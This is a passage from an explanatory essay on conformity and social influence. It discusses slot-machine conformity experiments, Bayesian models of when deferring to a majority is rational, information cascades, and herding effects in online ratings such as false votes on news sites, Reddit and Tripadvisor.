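| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1.65 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |

With an exponent of 3, the calculation for A is 6³ ÷ (6³ + 3³ + 1³), or 216 ÷ 244. In a choice between two options, an exponent of about 3.4 would give a person an 80% chance of copying a 60% majority.

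If someone's own experience gives A only a 20% chance, and they give the others a weight of 0.3, then with an exponent of 1 their chance of choosing A is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. Doubling the weight to 0.6 raises it to 44%. Keeping the weight at 0.3 and raising the exponent to 3 instead gives 41%. An experimenter who looked only at how often people chose A could hardly distinguish these two changes. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to see how people respond to different splits of opinion, including those in which their own experience agrees with the majority.

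### The slot machines

Toyokawa and colleagues estimated both numbers from an online experiment with 699 people, of whom 573 played in groups and 126 alone. Each person played 70 rounds, choosing one of three slot machines whose payouts varied around different averages. For the first 40 rounds, one machine was better than the other two. From round 41, without warning, one of the poor machines became the best. People in groups saw how many of the others had chosen each machine in the previous round. The researchers varied task uncertainty by changing how much the machines' payouts overlapped. When the payouts overlapped a lot, a player could use the best machine for a while and still not realise it was the best.

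In the published version, Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) reported these average exponents:

| Uncertainty | People in groups | Average exponent | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77 | 1.65 | 0.83 to 2.82 |
| Moderate | 98 | 3.00 | 1.57 to 4.85 |
| High | 398 | 2.67 | 1.80 to 3.73 |

People favoured popular machines more strongly when they had trouble telling the machines apart. When the task was easy, the average exponent could have been 1, which would mean no conformity bias. At moderate and high uncertainty, it was clearly above 1. The intervals overlap a good deal, so the table alone is not strong evidence of a difference between uncertainty levels, but Toyokawa and colleagues also found in a separate analysis that individuals' exponents rose with uncertainty.

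The other results complicate the idea that uncertainty makes people defer. As uncertainty rose, a smaller share of people copied popular choices at all, and the average weight on others' choices fell. The weight did not fall among people who favoured popular machines, so the drop came from the other players. Some of these avoided whatever was popular, and others seemed to ignore the numbers. Uncertainty did make the people who followed the majority follow it more strongly.

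Their share may have fallen partly because the researchers couldn't reliably detect exponents between 0 and 1, and so would have classed some weak copiers as choosing at random. But it would also be sensible for some people to stop copying. Everybody in a group faced the same confusing machines, so when a player had little idea which was best, the others probably had little idea either. In Asch's experiment, by contrast, the subject could see that the others had every means of answering correctly.

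On average, players gave others' choices a weight of about 0.3, less than half the weight they gave their own experience. This weight was higher in larger groups. The exponent, which measures how strongly players favoured the group's most popular choice, varied with uncertainty but not with group size.

This difference affects how groups behave. Toyokawa and colleagues simulated groups of 3, 10 and 30 players. When players copied heavily but in proportion to the numbers (a weight of 0.9 and an exponent of 1), large groups still found the new best machine after the change. When they copied just as heavily with an exponent of 3, groups settled on a good or a bad machine almost at random and stayed there. Groups of three escaped more easily, because two players who happened to try another machine at the same time were already a majority, while a group of ten would need six.

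The real groups never copied heavily enough to settle on a machine regardless of its quality, but they showed a milder version of the problem. At moderate uncertainty, people in groups chose better than people playing alone for most of the first 40 rounds, but worse in rounds 42 to 45, just after the change, when larger groups were also slower to leave the old favourite. Larger groups adapted better than smaller ones when uncertainty was low, and group size made little visible difference when it was high.

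Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, did not find disproportionate copying. They invited zoo visitors to write or draw answers to questions on cards, and varied the proportions of earlier answers that visitors saw. Visitors copied these answers weakly or roughly in proportion to how common they were. Toyokawa and colleagues' results suggest one way to reconcile the two studies, since their participants showed no clear bias when the task was easy, and zoo visitors filling in a card for a small prize may not have felt much need for help.

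### Feeling unsure

Researchers often use "difficulty" to mean three things that don't always go together: how often people get a question wrong by themselves, how unsure they feel, and how sure the others seem. Asch's lines, for example, were easy to judge, yet many of his subjects came to doubt their eyesight. Baron and colleagues made their task harder by showing photographs for less time, which presumably made participants less confident. The shorter time also gave participants a reason to think the other two witnesses had seen very little, so the experiment may understate how much people defer when only they are unsure.

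*The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments that measured people's confidence separately from their accuracy. The experiments involved 255 people in total, nearly all students at the University of St Andrews. In the first, 99 people chose between two imaginary feeding sites after seeing ten quick pictures of the apples at each. The better site had four more apples on average, but the numbers varied randomly, and one picture in ten showed a number generated using the other site's average.

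Participants who saw the pictures made a choice, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then saw what between 4 and 12 other people had supposedly chosen. The split ranged from 7 against 5 to a unanimous 4. Then they chose again. The experimenters told participants that some of the other people's choices were real and some invented, and that only trials with real ones would affect their pay, but did not say which those were. Because this avoided the need to lie, suspicion is less of a problem here than in experiments with confederates.

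People who disagreed with the majority were more likely to switch if they had been less confident in their own choice. They were also more likely to switch when the group was larger and when its members agreed more closely. These effects were independent, so lower confidence made people more likely to switch even when the group was large or nearly unanimous.

Less confident people were also more likely to have made the wrong first choice, so those who switched most readily had the most to gain from switching. Morgan and colleagues found the same two patterns in their second experiment, in which people decided whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles.

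The experimenters did not control how confident people felt, so something else might explain part of the link. A person who saw misleading pictures would feel less sure and would also be more likely to be wrong. A timid person might give low confidence ratings and give way easily, whatever the pictures showed. An experimenter could isolate the effect of confidence by using false feedback on earlier answers to raise or lower it, then asking everyone the same question.

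One group of people can be more confident than another without being more accurate. In Bhanot and Williamson's experiments, men reported more confidence than women before seeing anyone else's answers. If men are no more accurate, their greater confidence could explain some of the small difference in conformity between the sexes. The difference in confidence may also be small. The follow-up was designed to detect a gap of 0.15 points on a six-point scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

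### How sure the others seem

Asch's confederates always sounded certain, so his experiments can't show whether a hesitant majority would have had less influence. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) varied what people knew about a group's certainty. They took 135 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Users had posted 54,827 verdicts on these dilemmas, and the researchers used a language model to classify the comment accompanying each verdict as certain or uncertain.

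Then 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. Some saw how many forum users agreed and disagreed with them. Some saw how certain each side was, but not how many people were on it. Others saw both, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone judged the dilemmas again. Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weaker if the person changed the verdict or became less confident, and as stronger if the person kept the verdict and became more confident.

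| What participants saw | Judgement became weaker | Judgement became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How many were on each side | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the second leaves out people who were already at the top of the confidence scale. All three displays had a clear effect in both columns, although participants saw only percentages and no arguments.

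When participants saw only how certain the two sides were, they tended to move toward a side when it was more certain. When they could also see how many people were on each side, they still weakened their judgements less often if the people who agreed with them were more certain, but the certainty of opponents no longer made a clear difference. One possible reason is that people use certainty to guess the size of each side, which they don't need to do when they can see the numbers. On the forum, large majorities were usually more certain than the small minorities opposing them, so a confident side was often a large one.

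That would not explain why participants were still influenced by the certainty of people who agreed with them. They may have welcomed a reason to keep their view. People in the minority weakened their view less often when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority resist pressure when it is right, but could also keep it from being corrected when it is wrong.

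The researchers randomly assigned participants to displays, so the displays caused the differences in the table. They did not randomly assign levels of certainty, because each dilemma came with the certainty its commenters had expressed. Dilemmas on which one side sounded certain may also have differed in other ways, such as having one very good argument that participants could think of for themselves. Since these dilemmas, like Sherif's light, have no answer that anyone can check, the experiment can't show whether people who deferred to a confident group became more accurate.

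## When following the majority is good reasoning

When a question has a right answer, probability theory can show how much a lone subject should defer to the majority if he cares only about being right and not about what the others think of him.

The classic argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If people choose independently between two options, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Mercier and Morin illustrate the need for independence with two friends who both say that an acquaintance is rude. If both are thinking of the one time he was rude to a waiter, the second friend's opinion adds little to the first's. If he was only having a bad day, both friends are also wrong for the same reason.

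The blog post *Philosophical Majoritarianism* recommends following the majority by default, but says this works best when people have a range of opinions and biases, which then largely cancel out. Asch's subjects, by contrast, faced a unanimous majority.

### A model with shared errors

A simple model illustrates how much a possible shared error matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone looks. Anyone who judges independently is right with probability a. The lone subject thinks the answer is A, and then n other people all say B. There is a probability s that something, such as a bad viewing angle, has made all of them wrong. Otherwise they judge independently. Whatever might mislead them does not affect the subject.

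If B is right, the subject has made a mistake, which has probability 1 − a, and all the others have judged correctly, which has probability (1 − s) × a^n. If A is right, the subject has judged correctly, with probability a, and all the others are wrong. They could be wrong because they share an error or because each made a separate mistake, and the probability of one or the other is s + (1 − s) × (1 − a)^n. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines these:

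probability that the majority is right = (1 − a) × (1 − s) × a^n ÷ [(1 − a) × (1 − s) × a^n + a × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − a)^n)]

Suppose the subject faces three opponents, with s = 0.01 and a = 0.99, which is close to people's accuracy on Asch's lines. The subject's own judgement favours A by 0.99 to 0.01, or 99 to 1. The probability that all three opponents say B is 0.99 × 0.99³, or about 0.9606, if B is right, and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01³, or about 0.0100, if A is right. Their agreement therefore favours B by about 96 to 1. The two pieces of evidence nearly cancel, and the probability that the majority is right is 96 ÷ (96 + 99), or about 0.49.

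The same calculation gives these probabilities that the majority is right:

| Accuracy (a) | Chance of a shared error (s) | 1 opponent | 2 opponents | 3 opponents | 8 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | nearly 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

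If people never shared errors, two opponents would be enough to make the subject almost sure that he was wrong. A 1% chance of a shared error (s = 0.01) removes that certainty, and extra opponents can't restore it. Three people this accurate would all make separate mistakes only once in a million times, so if all three are wrong, they almost certainly share an error. A fourth person who agrees with them does nothing to rule that out. However many people choose B, their agreement can't favour it by more than 99 to 1.

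On easy questions, the subject has to compare the small probability that he has made a mistake with the small probability that the others share one. Asch's subjects could not have estimated either very well. With three opponents and an accuracy of 0.99, the majority is right with probability 0.66 if groups share an error once in 200 times, and 0.32 if they do so once in 50. Two sensible people could therefore give different answers. That might explain some of the variation among Asch's subjects, but it also makes the model hard to refute, since a suitable guess about how often groups share an error can justify either yielding or resisting.

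The model also covers only one question, while Asch's subjects disagreed with the majority on twelve. Someone who is right 99% of the time does not make twelve separate slips in twenty minutes. After a few disagreements, the subject had to suspect a lasting fault either in himself, such as poor eyesight or a misunderstood instruction, or in the others.

On a hard question, someone who wants the right answer should usually go along with the majority. If everyone is right only 70% of the time, an opposing majority of three is right with probability 0.80. With eight opponents, the probability drops to 0.71. Eight people judging independently would all be right only about 6% of the time, so their agreement suggests that something has influenced them all.

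Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, used a model of police line-ups to show that unanimous identifications can become weaker evidence of guilt as the number of witnesses grows. Using error rates from experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that a small share of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect has a 50% prior chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

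In their model, a biased line-up provides no information about guilt, so the probability of guilt moves back towards 50% after a very long run of agreement. In the two-answer model, a shared error always makes the majority wrong, so the probability that the majority is right eventually falls towards zero. This underestimates how likely very large majorities are to be right.

Gunn and colleagues suggest that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a similar insight, because it acquitted defendants whom all the judges condemned. The Talmud passage they quote explains the practice differently, saying that the court had to delay sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

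An independent ally changes the calculation far more than extra opponents do. His answer favours A by another 99 to 1, which makes the odds 9,801 (99 × 99) to 96 in favour of A. The probability that a majority of three is right falls from 0.49 to about 0.01. To still believe the majority, the subject would have to think that he and the ally had separately made the same rare mistake. The ally's answer is weaker evidence if the same thing could have misled them both. But even if the ally had a 10% chance of sharing a mistake made by the subject, the probability that the majority is right would be only about 0.10.

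### Were Asch's subjects irrational?

In the essay *Asch's Conformity Experiment* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it is "not a trivial question" whether Asch's subjects behaved irrationally. He cited Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that if two people start with the same probabilities, revise them by Bayes's rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, those estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on.

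Yudkowsky wrote that if three honest people looked at the same lines and disagreed with him, he hoped he would think they were probably right. He thought an honest subject should report what they saw and add that they had no reason to trust their own judgement over the majority's.

Aumann's theorem is a good reason to take other people's answers seriously, but it doesn't show that Asch's subjects should have adopted them, because it doesn't specify what people should agree on. If everyone in the room accepted the model above and knew what each person had seen, they could all agree that the majority had a 49% chance of being right. Asch's subjects also heard answers, not probabilities, and couldn't discuss them.

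Yudkowsky objected to the idea that the subjects were reasoning well, partly because conformity stops rising at about three opponents, although fifteen people should be much stronger evidence than three. Fifteen people are much stronger evidence if they judge independently. But if they may share errors, a truth-seeker's belief in the majority should also level off as the majority grows, so the plateau does not show that the subjects were irrational.

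However, the model does not fit Asch's results perfectly. It correctly implies that a single opponent should persuade hardly anyone, because an opponent no more accurate than the subject can never make the subject's answer less likely to be right than the opponent's. But with subjects as accurate as Asch's, the error rate should level off at two opponents, and it more than doubled between two and three. A third opponent would matter more to subjects who had begun to doubt their eyes, as the row for an accuracy of 0.7 shows. Asch's groups were also small.

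Yudkowsky's next objection, about the ally, was that someone who believes three people over one should be about as willing to believe six over two. This argument also assumes that people's judgements are independent. With a at 0.99 and s at 0.01, a majority of three against one is right with probability 0.49, and a majority of six against two with probability 0.01. Someone seeking the truth could therefore yield to a unanimous group and stop yielding as soon as one person agreed with him. But a person afraid of standing out would do the same, so the ally's effect is poor evidence for either explanation.

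Yudkowsky's point about dissenters who are also wrong holds up better. Representing such a dissenter requires adding a third answer, C, to the model. Suppose that any mistake, separate or shared, is equally likely to fall on either wrong answer. A looks correct to the subject, three people say B and an independent dissenter says C. The dissenter had the same 0.5% chance of saying C whether A or B is right, so his answer doesn't help the subject choose between them. It only makes C more plausible, leaving each answer with a probability of about one third. Yet when Asch's dissenter chose the most extreme line, subjects gave the correct answer 91% of the time.

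Fear of disapproval is still not the only possible explanation for this. Whatever misled the majority might cause other mistakes as well. Suppose it led one person in ten to say C, while an independent person would say C only once in 200 times. Hearing C would then be 20 times as likely if the majority had been misled. The wrong dissenter's effect therefore rules out only the simplest kind of truth-seeking.

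Private answers are a bigger problem for the truth-seeking account, because someone who wanted only to be right would give the same answer in private as aloud. When subjects wrote their answers down in one of Asch's variations, conformity fell by about two thirds. Deutsch and Gerard found a much smaller drop. Mercier and Morin cite Bond's meta-analysis as showing that people who answer Asch's question privately almost ignore the group. That is hard to reconcile with Bond's finding that levels of conformity were broadly similar for public and private answers. The evidence suggests that some subjects yielded for approval, but it doesn't show how many.

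Yudkowsky also pointed out that women conform more than men, so they can't both be deferring by exactly the right amount, but the average difference is small enough that both could be close. He also noted that people conform less when the right line is obvious, which is hard to explain if everyone conforms only to avoid standing out. The model predicts a large drop in conformity in this case, because raising everyone's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the probability that a majority of three is right from 0.49 to 0.09.

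### Information cascades

People can also end up sharing an error by copying one another. Two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons well. In an information cascade, each person sensibly copies the people who chose before them, so later choices add no new information.

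Suppose an urn contains three balls. It is equally likely to be a "red" urn, with two red balls and one blue, or a "blue" urn, with two blue and one red. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it secretly, put it back and announce which kind of urn they think it is. They hear all the earlier announcements but never see anyone else's ball. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they announce the colour of their own ball.

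| Person | Own ball | Balls the person knows of or can infer | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1 red | Red urn |
| 2 | Red | 2 red | Red urn |
| 3 | Blue | 2 red, 1 blue | Red urn |
| 4 | Blue | 2 red, 1 blue | Red urn |
| 5 | Blue | 2 red, 1 blue | Red urn |

The third person can tell that the first two drew red, because the second would have said "blue" after drawing a blue ball. Two red balls outweigh his own blue one, so he says "red". He would have said the same with a red ball, so the fourth person learns nothing from his answer and is in the same position as he was, as is everyone after that. All five people said "red" although three of them drew blue, and none of them made an error of reasoning.

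A cascade starts once one colour is two draws ahead. If the urn is blue, the first two people both draw red one time in nine and both draw blue four times in nine. Otherwise their draws cancel out and the next person starts afresh. One cascade in five is therefore wrong, however many people join it. If 25 people instead guessed without hearing one another, the majority would be right about 96% of the time.

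Banerjee called the outcome of this kind of herding inefficient, because people do what others are doing instead of using their own information. Bikhchandani and colleagues also used cascades to explain why fashions can change suddenly. A cascade of hundreds of people may depend on only two draws, so a little new public information can overturn it. If someone in the example showed everyone a blue ball, the next person to draw blue would have evenly balanced evidence and would say "blue". Cascades also depend on people hearing only one another's conclusions. If everyone announced the colour of their ball, each new person would add evidence.

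Learning from others can also combine people's information efficiently, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note in a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

Cascade theory suggests another reason why conformity may level off as the majority grows, as it did in Asch's experiments. If later members of the majority are copying earlier ones, seven answers provide about as much evidence as two.

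Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the urn game into an experiment in 1997, paying people for correct predictions. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early announcements made one possible. *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory* (Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein, 2005) repeated and extended the experiment with 227 people, and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions. People can join a cascade without making them, though, because counting the announcements often leads to the same choice.

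Mercier and Morin report that across later experiments, both correct and mistaken cascades were much rarer than the theory predicts. People chose somewhat at random and gave their own ball too much weight. They were also more likely to join a cascade when it had lasted longer, although in theory no one after the second person adds any information. Mercier and Morin argue that this was reasonable. Real people sometimes break a cascade when their own ball contradicts it, so a long unbroken run suggests that few of them drew the other colour.

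### Relying too much on oneself

People may therefore make too little use of others' answers. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this kind and found that when players would have done best to follow the others against their own evidence, they usually stuck with their own evidence. The average player went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

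Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a weaker bias in 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, nearly all from the same experiments. Weizsäcker had used the draws that happened to occur to estimate how reliable the private clues were. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values, which the players knew. They showed that Weizsäcker's method could make good players look stubborn. In one simulation of players who understood the evidence but sometimes made mistakes, Weizsäcker's method counted 61% of choices as correct when following others was best, while theirs counted 88%.

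With the true values, real players made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, compared with Weizsäcker's figure of 44%, and 92% of the time when they should have trusted their own evidence. The average player switched at odds of about 1.6 to 1. The mistakes were not very expensive, since players earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned in the first situation and 93% in the second. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also ran a new experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared. People seem to underuse others' choices in these games, but only moderately, and less with plenty of practice.

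The bias also appears outside these games. Mercier and Morin describe many experiments in which people gave their own opinion more weight than someone else's, though they had no reason to think themselves more competent. In another study, people consistently underestimated how likely a majority vote in an assembly was to pick the better of two options. Mercier and Morin think some caution makes sense in ordinary life, where other people may be careless or dishonest. There is less reason for caution in an urn game, where nobody gains by misleading the next player.

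These findings are compatible with Asch's results. Participants in the urn games have little approval to win or lose, so the games mostly measure how people use evidence. The same person could undervalue other people's opinions and still go along with a group to avoid embarrassment.

### Judging whether sources are independent

Someone seeking the truth also needs to know why people agree. According to Mercier and Morin, people notice concrete reasons for agreement but ignore statistical signs of it. In one study, researchers told participants that several forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8, meaning that the forecasters tended to be wrong together. Participants failed to allow for this, and they did no better when they had to work out the correlation from a list of past forecasts.

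People can give a majority less weight when they know its members did not form their opinions independently. In a 2005 experiment by Lucian Conway and Mark Schaller, participants played an executive whose colleagues all favoured the same purchase. They were more willing to choose the alternative if the boss had ordered the colleagues to agree. In a 2015 study, adults and four-year-olds had to decide which of two groups to trust. Everyone in one group had seen the evidence, while only one person in the other had seen it and the rest had passed on what they heard. Adults trusted the eyewitnesses even when four of them disagreed with a chain of six. Four-year-olds did so only when the groups were the same size.

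People don't always discount by the right amount. In another experiment, when three informants all relied on the same piece of evidence, participants trusted them less than three with separate evidence, but still too much. Wilder's participants made the opposite mistake by discounting a discussion group whose members had formed their opinions separately. They also found four people more persuasive as two pairs than as one group. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses Wilder's work to explain why adding people to a majority has less and less effect. Once listeners see a group rather than individuals, it matters little whether it has four members or six.

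People sometimes miss a shared source even when it is visible. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave participants several sources that agreed. In one condition the sources drew on independent evidence, and in another they all relied on a single primary source. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in both cases. Mercier and Morin describe a version in which newspaper articles cited either several experts or the same one, and they offer a partial defence of the participants' confidence. If several newspapers choose to rely on one expert, readers may take that as a sign that the expert is good. That could justify some extra confidence, but it's hard to see why it should count for as much as several experts reaching the same conclusion separately.

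Mercier and Morin propose an evolutionary explanation for the overall pattern. People have always been able to ask where someone heard something, and languages have ways of marking the source of a claim, but correlation coefficients are new. The newspaper result does not fit this explanation well, because the articles named their experts. Practice may also matter, since financial professionals seem able to allow for analysts who copy one another.

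## How a visible score changes the next rating

Asch's subjects had to answer aloud in front of about seven other men. Someone rating a restaurant online is alone, but has usually seen a score first, which may be an earlier rating, an average or a count of votes. Researchers call it herding when later ratings move toward the scores that raters have already seen.

Most of the differences between a rating site and Asch's classroom should make people conform less. Raters often use a made-up name, and nobody will stare at them if they disagree, so they have less reason to conform for approval. An average score also creates less social pressure than a row of people answering aloud. If the average is 4.2 stars, some people must have given fewer than five, so a critic knows he isn't the only one. But an average of several hundred ratings may be stronger evidence than seven people's answers.

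Informational influence is weaker in matters of taste. Other people's ratings are useful evidence of whether a restaurant is worth trying, but someone rating it has already eaten there and knows whether he enjoyed it. Because matters of taste have no right answer, researchers also can't count errors as Asch did, and can only measure whether ratings shift.

Rating is also optional. People who disagree with the average can close the page, so they don't face the normative pressure that Asch's subjects did. But the score then leaves out their opinions, and researchers can't tell how many such people there were.

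### Why early and late ratings agree

*Are Minority Opinions Shared Less* tracked 76 products on Amazon for about six weeks. Products with higher average ratings at the start also received higher ratings later, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.72. These correlations alone don't show herding, because early and late ratings would have agreed even if no buyer had seen anyone else's. A kettle that works well, for example, pleases early and late buyers alike.

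To detect herding, a researcher needs the visible score to vary for reasons unrelated to quality. The researcher can falsify scores at random, or find a site that displays scores in a slightly arbitrary way, so that two equally good products appear to have different scores.

### A false vote

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes the best-known experiment of the first kind, which tested whether a single false vote could change how people judged comments on a news site. Users voted one another's comments up or down, and a comment's score was its up-votes minus its down-votes. The researchers randomly gave some new comments a false up-vote and others a false down-vote, and left the rest alone as a control group. *Views you can use* (Dizikes, 2013) reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, on a site that the researchers could not name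 for legal reasons.

The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than if the researchers had left it alone. This is a relative increase, so if one viewer in 20 would have voted a comment up anyway, about one in 15 would do so after a false up-vote. These viewers were no more likely than others to vote the comment down, so they did not correct the false vote.

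The effect lasted. Sinan Aral, one of the three researchers, wrote in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that a false up-vote raised comments' final scores by 25%. The average score on the site was 1.9, so this amounts to about half a vote. But comments with a false up-vote were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more, which was rare.

False down-votes made later users more likely to vote a comment down, but increased up-votes even more, and the final scores were about the same as in the control group. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explained that some people herded on the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. Aral suggested that people are more sceptical of negative opinions than of positive ones, but he told the Daily Herald that the experiment "does not reveal the psychology behind people's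 decisions".

A false vote can raise a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion. False up-votes and false down-votes both made people more likely to vote, and users of this site tended to vote up. If 80% of votes are up-votes, each extra vote adds 0.6 to the score on average. The researchers therefore followed individual users over time. Taylor says they found little sign that the false votes had attracted people who were already inclined to vote up, and some evidence that the same kinds of people had voted up more often. He says they concluded that changed opinion was "at least one significant component" of the effect. Aral makes the stronger claim that negative raters became positive ones. Taylor's claim is safer, because nobody asked these users whether they had come to like the comments more, and we can't tell private acceptance from public compliance by their votes alone.

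False up-votes led to herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The network scientist Duncan Watts asked whether the bias toward positive herding was specific to this site. The differences between topics make this a reasonable question, although an effect can also go undetected in a topic with too few comments.

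### False votes on Reddit

A second team tried false votes on Reddit, a much larger site where users vote on both posts and comments. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports an experiment in which the researchers' program picked the newest post every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014. The program voted the post up, voted it down or left it alone, with equal probability, and waited up to an hour before voting. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) added a similar experiment on comments.

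| Experiment | How the site ordered items | Final score after a false up-vote | Final score after a false down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | By time | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Reddit, 93,019 posts | By votes | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit, 96,486 comments | By votes | No clear change in the average | 37% lower |

The second column probably explains much of the disagreement. On Reddit, an up-vote moves a post up the page, where more people see it. Since most votes are up-votes, more viewers usually mean a higher score, even if viewers ignore the score. Glenski and Weninger attribute the rise in posts' scores largely to visibility, and suspect that it also explains the large fall for comments. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so one early down-vote in a long discussion may hide a comment from nearly everyone. Votes did not affect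 the order of comments on the site that Muchnik and colleagues used, so their experiment is much better evidence that seeing a score changes how people vote.

A few very popular posts largely determine the Reddit averages. At least half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and a false up-vote did not change the median. It did make a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, but so few posts reach that score that this figure is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests.

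The comment experiment has a more serious problem. The program was supposed to choose among the three treatments with equal probability, but 35,704 comments received an up-vote, 31,830 a down-vote and 28,952 neither. Chance would almost never produce gaps of more than about a thousand. Something else must have affected which comments ended up in each group, so the groups may have differed before anyone voted. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size, as they should have been.

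In a survey that Glenski and Weninger describe, Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted. Their answers are weak evidence against herding, since Asch's subjects similarly denied that an ally had helped them stay independent.

### When 4.25 becomes 4.5

Researchers can rarely falsify scores on a large commercial site, but the site's rounding can serve the same purpose. Tripadvisor rounded restaurants' average ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 4.24 appeared with 4.0 stars and one averaging 4.25 appeared with 4.5. The two are almost certainly about equally good, so if the next reviewers rate the second noticeably higher, the display is probably the reason.

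Chaves (2023), in *Culture and Social Influence*, studied 369,457 reviews of 10,282 restaurants, written between 2015 and 2019. He calculated the average rating each reviewer would have seen and compared restaurants within 0.1 stars of a rounding point. He also scored each reviewer's country on a scale from collectivist to individualist, because Bond and Smith had found more conformity in collectivist countries.

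In the least individualistic countries, an extra half star on display raised the next rating by about 0.1 stars. The effect shrank as individualism increased, and it was close to zero in the most individualistic countries, such as the United States. A simple formula helps to interpret these numbers:

rating given = (1 − w) × own opinion + w × visible score

The weight w measures how much the visible score changes the rating. If raising the visible score by half a star raises the rating by 0.1 stars, w is 0.2. Reviewers who thought dinner deserved three stars and saw a score of 4.5 would then give 3.3 stars on average. Each reviewer can only give whole stars, so a few more of them choose the higher number. In collectivist countries, the share giving five stars rose from 40% to 43% when the displayed score changed from 4.0 to 4.5.

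The figure of 0.1 stars describes one end of the scale. Chaves's estimates imply that a reviewer from a country with the average level of individualism in his sample would add only about 0.01 to 0.04 stars, which puts w between 0.02 and 0.08. He also excluded people with 20 reviews or fewer, because many of them seem to post only when a meal delights them. Including them made the effect smaller still.

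Rounding is not a true experiment, since diners may have used the stars to choose the restaurant. Those who chose one despite its 4.0 stars may especially like it, and those who chose one with 4.5 may be harder to please because they expect more. Either effect would make herding look weaker than it was. Chaves found no sudden change in the restaurants' prices or ages, or in the reviewers' nationality or experience, at the rounding points. He also looked for jumps at averages such as 4.1 and 4.6, where the display does not change, and found none. These checks are fairly convincing evidence that the stars caused the difference, and that it was small for most reviewers.

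### Professionals who see earlier ratings

Botelho (2024), in *From Audience to Evaluator*, found much stronger herding among investment professionals, who might be expected to resist it. They worked mostly at hedge funds and mutual funds, and used a platform to post stock recommendations and rate one another's. According to *We Follow The Herd When Ratings Are Used*, a summary of the research, they gave each recommendation one to five stars for the quality of the analysis and one to five for the return they expected. The platform hid the first four ratings of each recommendation, then showed the average.

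Once the average was visible, new ratings were 54% to 63% closer to it. If nothing else had changed, w would be more than half, far higher than any value Chaves found. The professionals rated anonymously, so they could not have been protecting their reputations. Botelho concluded that they mostly deferred to their peers, assuming the others knew better. They had little reason to defer, because he found no evidence that a recommendation's initial ratings were related to its long-term performance.

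Only recommendations that had already attracted four ratings had a visible average, so visibility was not random. Some convergence would also happen without any influence, because an average of four ratings varies less than a single rating. Even if raters judge independently, the fifth rater will typically be about 20% closer to the average of the first four than the second rater was to the first. But this effect is much smaller than the one Botelho found, and it would appear gradually, while his professionals converged as soon as the average appeared.

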